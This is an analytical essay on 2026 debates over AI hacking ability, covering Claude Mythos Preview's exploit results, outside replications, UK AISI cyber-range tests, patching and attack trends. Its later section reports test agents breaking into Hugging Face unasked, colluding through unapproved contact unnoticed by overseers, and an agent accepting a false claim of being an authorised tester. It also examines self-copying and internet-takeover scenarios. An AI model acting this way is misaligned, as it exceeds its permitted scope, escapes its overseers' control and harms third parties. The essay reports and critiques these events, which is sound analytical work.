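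They report that the model found thousands of serious zero-days this way, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain servers. Another company had got an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

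Readers had to take most of this on trust, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. Its contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this rate held for the remaining reports, there would be more than a thousand critical flaws. The rate might not hold, because Anthropic sent the reports that looked most severe for checking first.

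The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so a fairer estimate is a few hundred dollars per finding, which is still cheap.

Anthropic engineers with no security training reportedly asked Claude Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning. That would be a large uplift for non-experts. But it is an anecdote, and an Anthropic engineer knows far more about software than most people who buy stolen passwords.

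The model also failed at some tasks. It scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. It did better when it started from an ordinary user account on the machine, where it combined two to four flaws to take full control.

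### The Firefox test

In a test on the Firefox browser described in the announcement, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Anthropic explains the test in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147. For each group, it had five attempts to turn a crash into an exploit that could copy a secret file. The 181 exploits came from 250 attempts, a success rate of 72%, but almost all of them relied on the same two bugs. Across this test and a second version without those two bugs, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

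The test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops code that has taken over a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. So an exploit from the test could not, on its own, have taken over the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. Carlini and colleagues disclose the omission in a footnote, but they later write that every exploit in their post worked on a "fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", which isn't true of the 181 exploits from this test.

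The test is still good evidence for comparing the models, since both faced the same reduced defences. In a second experiment, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched ones. Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that combined four flaws and did escape a browser's sandbox, but they could not publish the details because the flaws were unpatched.

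Schneier, one of the announcement's best-known critics, overstated what Mythos had done with Firefox. He wrote that it had turned flaws "it found" into "181 usable attacks", but an older model had found the flaws, and the attacks were not usable against a normal copy of the browser.

### What Schneier disputed

On 13 April, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. In the same post he accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human involvement and find more complex flaws than before. He thought the people panicking were right about the problem, though the big change might have come six months earlier or might come six months later.

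Schneier disputed that Mythos was a breakthrough, but not that AI could hack. He told defenders to prepare for a world in which zero-day exploits are "dime-a-dozen" and many attackers can do far more than their own skills allow. Anthropic was giving much the same advice. Someone who saw only the title of his interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), could easily have concluded there was nothing to prepare for.

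His position on Mythos hardened. In the interview he said the evidence suggested it "might not be" a step change. After Anthropic published a progress report on Glasswing, he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched yet and that Anthropic would not release its data. Patching was slow because people had to check each report before a maintainer saw it, but the complaint about the data was fair.

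### What AISLE tested

Schneier's main evidence came from AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find and fix software flaws. He wrote that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's discoveries with "older, cheaper, public models". AISLE's test was much narrower than that. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE cut the one faulty function out of FreeBSD, told the models that the function handled data arriving from the network, and asked whether it was secure. All eight models spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another called the code robust.

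After a reader challenged the result, Fort also gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Six of them got three tries each, and in 12 of the 18 tries the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, and said the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

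Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which five are faulty. A model that catches all five but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones would produce about 6,700 reports, or more than 1,300 for each real flaw. Repaired functions still look a lot like faulty ones, so the false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower. But even at 2%, a reviewer would have to read about 200 false alarms to find the five real flaws.

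Anthropic had narrowed the search too, by ranking the files and starting each copy of the model on a promising one. But a whole file contains much more code than one function, and Mythos Preview got no hints about where to look. It could also run the program to check a suspicion, while AISLE's models could only answer questions. Fort acknowledges all of this, calls the results an upper bound on what the small models could do in an autonomous search, and says AISLE is not claiming that Mythos is incapable.

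Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this view because such a system is its business. AISLE's better evidence is in a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where Fort reports that public records for one FreeBSD release cycle credit AISLE and Anthropic with three flaws each. Because these flaws were found by searching real software, they show that Anthropic wasn't the only company able to find such flaws, but they don't show that a small model could have found them unaided.

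Neither comparison covers the ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, which was Anthropic's main concern about the model according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). AISLE's small models could talk sensibly about how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE never had them build and run an exploit.

### An outside review

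In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Its index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit writing therefore held up.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. The best test was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found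 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. On this point Schneier was closer to the truth than Anthropic, though "just not true" overstated the evidence. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went further than Schneier and testified that the latest models did not reflect "a sudden jump". It cited a forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark that had turned out roughly right. But models' ability to exploit software could jump even if their ability to fix it improved steadily, so the example does little to rebut Epoch AI's result.

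### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but does not sell them, had been measuring hacking ability since 2023. It published its first results on Mythos Preview within days of the launch, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

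AISI also tested Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that GPT-5.5 later completed. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this does not necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network.

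A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished both ranges. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing's members had been using this stronger version since April, so AISI's first results had understated the ability of the model in use.

| Range | Model | When reported | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
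| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later result | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
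| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A difference between two and three successes is therefore not evidence of a difference in ability, and even the rise from three to six could be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

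Small gains in reliability at each step also compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need 98.4%. A threat model that treats a 70% failure rate as safe could therefore be out of date after an improvement of about two percentage points per step.

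AISI noted that the attacker starts inside the network in both ranges, so the tests don't measure the first break-in. The ranges also had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against well-defended ones. A bank with a security team on duty all night can reasonably give the result less weight, but many small companies have nobody watching their networks, so the lack of defenders in the tests gives them no reason to discount the result.

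AISI promised harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. They found routes the designers had not intended. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

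Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A setup error gave the model a head start, and once again no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. But 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under those conditions, which is far stronger evidence than anything AISI had in April. Zero Energy partly answers the question AISI left open, since stronger protections did not stop the models, but it doesn't show whether an alert defender would.

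Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised AISI on the new ranges, responded the same day. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* states that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Microsoft had used nearly the same words about its misreported 54% click rate. The NCSC's statement had a real measurement behind it, but that measurement doesn't cover organizations with active defenders. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organizations to put fewer systems on the internet and to patch within hours.

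### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders time before similar models became widely available. About three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. That was only partly right, because AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing's members had was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index.

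On 9 June Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor in two forms, one of which, Claude Fable 5, it describes as the form for general use. Fable 5 came with safeguards, but its release ended a period of about two months in which only selected defenders could use a model of this class. By December OpenAI's models had far exceeded what AISI measured in April.

Safeguards don't help with models that anyone can download and modify. In 2025 such models trailed the best ones in hacking ability by six to ten months. AISI said the gap had since narrowed, though its data ended in February 2026. AISI would not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

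### Patches and the people who install them

Schneier's complaint that almost nothing had been patched was out of date by autumn. According to a headline in the *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, Firefox fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The Linux project patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI in general, and nobody has published how many of these flaws Mythos Preview found.

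These figures support Anthropic's claim that large numbers of serious flaws remained to be found. They also mean a lot of work for maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to confirm and repair each flaw. Anthropic's own contractors could not check reports as fast as the model wrote them. Carlini and colleagues warned that the company might eventually have to relax its rule that a person reviews every report, which would leave more of the checking to the maintainers.

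Then every customer has to install the patches, which organizations were already slow to do. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that, in a test on flaws from January and February, Mythos wrote its first proof-of-concept exploit for a patched Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A record number of patches therefore makes companies safer if they install them quickly, but can leave slower ones worse off than before.

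### Attacks

The wave of attacks that many people feared in April was slow to appear. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had followed. Officials said much the same in early November. Google's count of zero-days in use had doubled in August, but it was still far smaller than the thousand flaws patched in Linux alone.

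On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The two November statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can rise steeply from a low base without changing the total much.

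Nobody seems to have publicly traced a criminal attack to Mythos Preview. Limited access may be part of the reason, but the attackers the NCSC described had little need for Mythos. They were using much weaker models against unpatched systems and other familiar weaknesses. A company that responded to the Mythos announcement by preparing mainly for exotic zero-days would have been focused on the wrong threat in November 2026, while one that dismissed the announcement as marketing and kept patching slowly would have been exposed to these attacks.

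Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders is still in dispute. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the long run, after a difficult transition. Schneier thought in April that defenders had a temporary advantage, because finding a flaw to fix it takes less skill than finding and exploiting it. By September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, was arguing that attackers had the near-term advantage because defenders can't yet use AI as freely.

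## The 2026 warning that AI agents could take over the internet

In mid-2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into outside computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was running a hacking test at the time, so it already knew the agents could hack. It misjudged what they would do with that ability and how well it was supervising them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company noticed months of unapproved contact between its models only after the attack. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a coordinated attack that lasted several days. According to Axios' *AI's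 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can "no longer guarantee" that their agents will stay inside a test.

OpenAI tested its hacking agents on the assumption that they would stay inside the test environment. That assumption was an estimate of what the models could do, and it was too low. Most of the people who underestimated AI in the earlier disputes were outsiders with little data, but OpenAI had more data on these models than anyone else.

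### What Amodei forecast

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of AI (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a swarm of more capable agents with "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe.

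In a single sentence, Amodei worries that such a swarm "could be capable", 6 to 12 months from then, of using a "persistent botnet" to seize control of "the entire internet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He adds that this could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

The swarm in the forecast is more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face and equally misaligned, meaning inclined to pursue goals its developers never gave it. The forecast's dates depend on AI improving at an accelerating rate. The phrase "could be capable" describes the swarm's potential abilities, so Amodei did not predict that one would take over the internet.

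Journalists shortened the forecast the same day. In the summary line of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", with the later date and the conditions left out. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) keeps the range in the headline, but its first sentence has "within half a year", which presents Amodei's earliest date as the latest.

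Six to 12 months from publication is mid-March to mid-September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. It may be hard to judge even then, because if no such botnet appears, Amodei could reply that a swarm had the ability but never used it, or that companies slowed down as he had asked. A forecast that agents would control ten million computers against their owners' will by September 2027 would be much easier to check.

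Amodei also gave no probability, which a threat model needs. If the damage were $300 billion, a 10% chance would mean an expected loss of $30 billion, and a 0.01% chance would mean $30 million. A government would respond very differently to those figures, and both are compatible with what he wrote.

### Martin's reply

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, replied within a day or so that this "is not a credible warning". Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Martin objected because Amodei had not explained how the agents would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement.

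According to the fuller account in Brenner's *AI Security Risks* (2026), Martin called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". He argued that it works only if three decades of defences are missing or fail. These include dividing networks into separate parts, monitoring them, filtering floods of hostile traffic, and working jointly to take down botnets. He also saw no credible explanation of how one swarm could keep control of so many different kinds of equipment and software.

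Martin is right about the essay. An ordinary security warning names a flaw, the software it affects and a remedy, and Amodei offered none of these. The variety of systems on the internet is also a real obstacle to a takeover, because a flaw in one operating system usually gives an attacker no way into another.

But Martin's list describes defences that many organizations lack or neglect, as their slow patching shows. A swarm that could enter only badly defended systems would take over far less than the entire internet, but it might still do enormous harm. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, who says agents would have a global impact if they compromised just a few widely used software providers. So Martin's objection is much stronger against "the entire internet" than against "hundreds of billions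 of dollars".

Some other critics went further than he did. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible, even for AI agents. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, which seems the better point. It could mean controlling every device, or just enough of them to knock out the services everyone else depends on, and the second would be far easier.

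### Tait's point about hardware

Matt Tait, who used to work at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that the largest models run only on very expensive specialized machines that are "functionally supercomputers". He concluded that there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models extracting themselves and running in the wild, because such machines exist almost entirely in data centres.

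Johnson contrasts this with a claim by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported his resignation two days before Amodei's essay. Coxon had told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a leading model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait's point answers this well, since thousands of ordinary computers could not run such a model. It is a weaker answer to the possibility of a model copying itself to another data centre, and it doesn't apply to smaller models, such as the one used in the PromptLock prototype, which anyone can download and run.

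Amodei's claim is different, because the computers in a botnet don't have to run the model that controls them. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a real case, the dental clinic botnet that Trend Micro analysed. The hacker told Google's AI agent that he was an authorized security tester, and it accepted this claim. The eight infected computers ran ordinary malware and needed no special hardware.

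Hardware also matters to Amodei's forecast because the owner of a data centre can switch off a swarm that can't leave it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that hijacked devices cost a traditional botnet's owner very little to run, but an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. The company that runs a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can only cut off a swarm it has noticed, though, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing.

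### The forecast as a chain of steps

For Amodei's scenario to happen, every step in this table would have to happen:

| Step | Measured | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents jointly attack targets nobody gave them | OpenAI's agents did this in a test | More capable agents will behave no better | How often it would happen with every safeguard on |
| They break into a vast range of systems | Models have taken over simulated company networks that nobody was defending | The same skill works on defended networks of every kind | What share of real networks they could enter |
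| They keep control of the hijacked computers | A criminal with an AI agent ran a botnet of eight computers | Agents could rebuild a botnet faster than defenders dismantle it | How long a very large one would last |
| Nobody switches the agents off | OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour late | Another developer might notice too late | Whether agents could get computing power elsewhere |
| The damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | The Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage | Damage grows with the agents' abilities | How Amodei arrived at the figure |

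The first step rests on very little data. The Hugging Face attack happened during a hacking test before the models' release, and Sabin notes that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous behaviour. The attack therefore shows how the agents behaved with fewer protections than a released model would have. According to the Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), experts find it "increasingly plausible" that AI could break away and follow its own agenda. Their informed opinion should count for something, but nobody has measured whether misalignment stays the same as models become more capable.

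Much of the evidence that Sabin collects in Amodei's favour concerns people who use AI to hack. Some attackers switched to open models when Claude's safeguards hindered them. Researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking anything. These cases are relevant to the second step because they show what AI can help attackers do, but they provide little evidence about the first because people chose the targets.

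Anthropic's own research on misuse is less dramatic than its chief executive's essay. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Its analysts considered mass-produced exploits a danger, but thought the greater risk was that attackers could work faster at every stage of an attack, against more targets and with fewer resources.

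Amodei's assumption of rapid progress is better supported, because models improved a lot at AISI's simulated attacks between April and December 2026. But each test involved one small network with no defenders, while the internet consists of a huge number of networks that different people run and repair.

The gap in scale at the third step is just as wide. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, Kapko (2026) calls a botnet of more than 3,400 compromised servers "sweeping". Some older botnets, built from poorly secured household devices, were far larger, but none came close to controlling the entire internet. Takedowns can also work, at least for a while, as the one against Tycoon2FA did. Amodei's word "persistent" depends on whether agents could recover from a takedown faster than a criminal gang can, which is still an open question.

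Disagreements about each step lead to much larger disagreements about the whole. For example, using invented numbers, someone who gives each of the five steps a 90% chance gets an overall probability of 59%. At 50% per step it is about 3%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. Each figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. A swarm that had beaten thousands of security teams would probably be good at keeping control too, so a sceptic who judges each step separately will get an overall probability that is too low.

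### Milder warnings

Amodei's company had joined a more modest warning two weeks earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 people who signed an open letter on 27 August, the day after the outside researchers published their findings on Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before attackers used AI for sophisticated attacks on hospitals, technology firms and other organizations.

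This claim is about human attackers and doesn't require any model to disobey its developer. It also had far more evidence, and the AI-assisted attacks that Google and the NCSC reported in November added to it. But the phrase "limited window" has the same weakness as Amodei's sentence, because it gives no closing date, so nobody could ever show that the window had stayed open.

NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years, a prediction that people can check. The agency blamed "tech on the cheap", which had left organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could uncover. A water company can act on this warning by replacing old equipment, but it could only improve the same defences against a swarm that takes over the entire internet.

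Official language has since become stronger again, though it is still much milder than Amodei's. According to the Associated Press's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026), a British spy chief told the world in early December to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead". She also urged developers to open their labs to testing.

### What followed

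Amodei does not seem to have answered Martin publicly by early December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more generally for slowing down, on the grounds that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. By then Anthropic had started working with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, as he had promised in September.

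The Hugging Face attack is reason enough to support outside evaluators, even for people who don't believe in an internet-wide botnet. The forecast may have weakened the case for them. Brenner, who takes the attack seriously, complains that jumping from one incident to the takeover of the internet gives opponents "an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne made a similar complaint to Johnson. He thought the break-ins deserved attention, but he also thought people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when businesses should have been strengthening their systems.

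Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, told Johnson that AI companies could instead monitor their agents, restrict what the agents are allowed to do, and look for unusual behaviour. He admitted that this would mean giving up some capability and speed. The companies would also have to include the agents they are testing among the possible attackers in their own threat models.

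## Why each error occurs and what it costs

The eight disputes produced both overstatements and understatements, sometimes within a single argument. For each dispute, the table lists one disputed claim and the link that failed in the chain from capability to adoption to successful attacks to harm.

| Case | Disputed claim | Direction of error | Link that failed | Evidence of effect on defenders |
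|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploits, 2024 | AI hacking is a "false narrative" | Too low | Capability | None; patching slowed in 2025, but under a growing workload |
| Phishing | Criminals' AI emails get 54% of people to click | Too high | Success | Advice to staff is changing; no known change in spending |
| Ransomware | AI drives 80% of attacks | Too high | Adoption | One vendor used the figure in marketing; no known change in spending |
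| 2024 elections | AI fakes will overwhelm voters | Too high | Adoption and success | 15 US states passed laws in 2024 |
| Biological weapons | Chatbots can help untrained people start a pandemic | Too high for the evidence of 2023 | Success | A US order to test models |
| Espionage, 2025 | The operational impact is probably "zero" | Too low | Number of attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It is mostly marketing hype | Too low on exploit writing | Capability | None from the dismissal; the launch itself gave about 50 organizations early access |
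| Internet-wide botnet | Agents could take over the internet in 6–12 months | Too high for the evidence so far | Success at that scale | None |

Most of the overstated claims went wrong after the capability link. People assumed that more attackers would use AI, or that their attacks would succeed more often, than anyone had shown. The understated claims were wrong about either capability itself or how many more attacks a familiar technique would allow. Only the elections and biology rows record a clear change in policy. "None" means only that no effect has become public.

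### Why claims come out too high

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applied political scientists' term "threat inflation" to computer security. The term means an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". An inflationary claim about AI can arise without any such attempt, for example when a journalist misreads a press release. But the motives that Brito and Watkins describe are easy to find in disputes about AI too.

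Their clearest examples are from the Cold War. In the 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in bombers, and many of them opposed President Eisenhower's cuts to a new bomber, the B-70. Seventy of the 96 senators had a major part of the B-70 programme in their states. In 1959 the head of the Air Force told the Senate that the United States was "way ahead". The administration nearly doubled the B-70's budget anyway, days before the 1960 election. In a similar dispute over missiles, the Air Force, which stood to get the money for new ones, estimated that the Soviets had 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviets had fewer than 100.

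Such errors last because some people gain a lot from them, while each taxpayer loses too little to fight them. Inaccurate AI statistics last for much the same reason. A company that sells protection against AI attacks can profit from an alarming number for months, and no single reader has much reason to spend an afternoon checking it.

Some of the buyers also want alarming numbers. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the market research firm Forrester, tells security leaders to use AI companies' reports of misuse as "ammo" to "get more budget, defend headcount". This gives a security department a reason to pass the numbers on unchecked, though it may be sensible advice if the department is underfunded. Forrester also says the reports are partly marketing, because they let an AI company show customers that it caught the attackers.

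A claim also seems better supported each time somebody prominent repeats it. In 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney cited a New York Times story as public evidence that Iraq was seeking parts for a nuclear programme, but the story's sources were anonymous officials in his own administration. The 54% phishing figure spread in a similar way, apparently without anyone planning it. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written in 2026 to argue that fears of autonomous AI attacks are misplaced, says Microsoft "has found" that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing. Microsoft had taken the comparison from a trial with 101 volunteers. CSIS repeated an exaggerated number, even while arguing against exaggeration, because it came from a company with excellent data.

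Counting is another source of error. In 2008 a commission convened by the same think tank warned that outsiders probed US Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see if the door is unlocked. A department official later put the number at 360 million a day. The gap suggests there was little agreement on what counted as a probe.

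Counting every attack by someone who uses AI as an AI attack has the same weakness. CSIS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, and points out that most of these attacks used existing methods. Such a number can rise while the danger stays the same. Suppose 100 gangs each carry out ten attacks a year, and 20 of them use AI. The next year 38 use it, and every gang still carries out ten attacks. Attacks by gangs that use AI have risen 90%, from 200 to 380, but the total is still 1,000.

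None of this means a threat isn't real. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, Princeton CITP's reply to Brito and Watkins, grants that defence contractors flocked to computer security for the money, but notes that researchers were discussing the problems long before then. It also says that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you probably live in a bad neighbourhood. That is fair, but it supports decent security rather than preparation for war.

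### Why claims come out too low

The simplest cause of understatement is applying old results to new models, which Bowman documented in 2021. A related mistake, which Todd (2026) admits making in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is expecting scores to rise by a fixed amount when they are doubling. On a steady doubling trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect 6% next, when the trend would give 8% and then 16%. The doubling has to slow down as scores approach 100%, but a model that fails 96% of a hacking test may be much closer to being useful than it looks.

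Professional cynicism is harder to fix because people in security learned it from experience. According to Forrester, security companies reveal their own breaches only when forced to, and customers often have to sign confidentiality agreements to get any details. Suppose nine out of ten alarming announcements from such companies are puffery. A manager who dismisses all of them is then right 90% of the time, which feels like good judgement, but also dismisses the one that matters. Forrester's strongest argument against this habit is that only AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do. A defender who ignores their reports can't get the same evidence elsewhere.

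Secrecy also lowers estimates. Princeton CITP describes senior managers in the software industry who discounted threats because nobody could show them hard data. AI makes such discounting more likely, since an email or malware rarely shows who or what wrote it.

The most tempting error is to treat what hasn't been seen yet as impossible. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published after Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI argues from past losses. NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, while very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Schneier told Transformer that the results of early attempts to break into a network with AI "aren't great", though "not zero".

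Both were reasonable summaries of the record. But Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, objected that nobody had lived with language models before, so "there isn't a database for it". Past losses come from a period when skilled people had to do the work, and they are a good guide only while that remains true. By April 2026 a model had completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network. Schneier had expected the tools to improve, and Transformer's headline ends with "for now at least". Readers who dropped those qualifications would not know to check the claims again.

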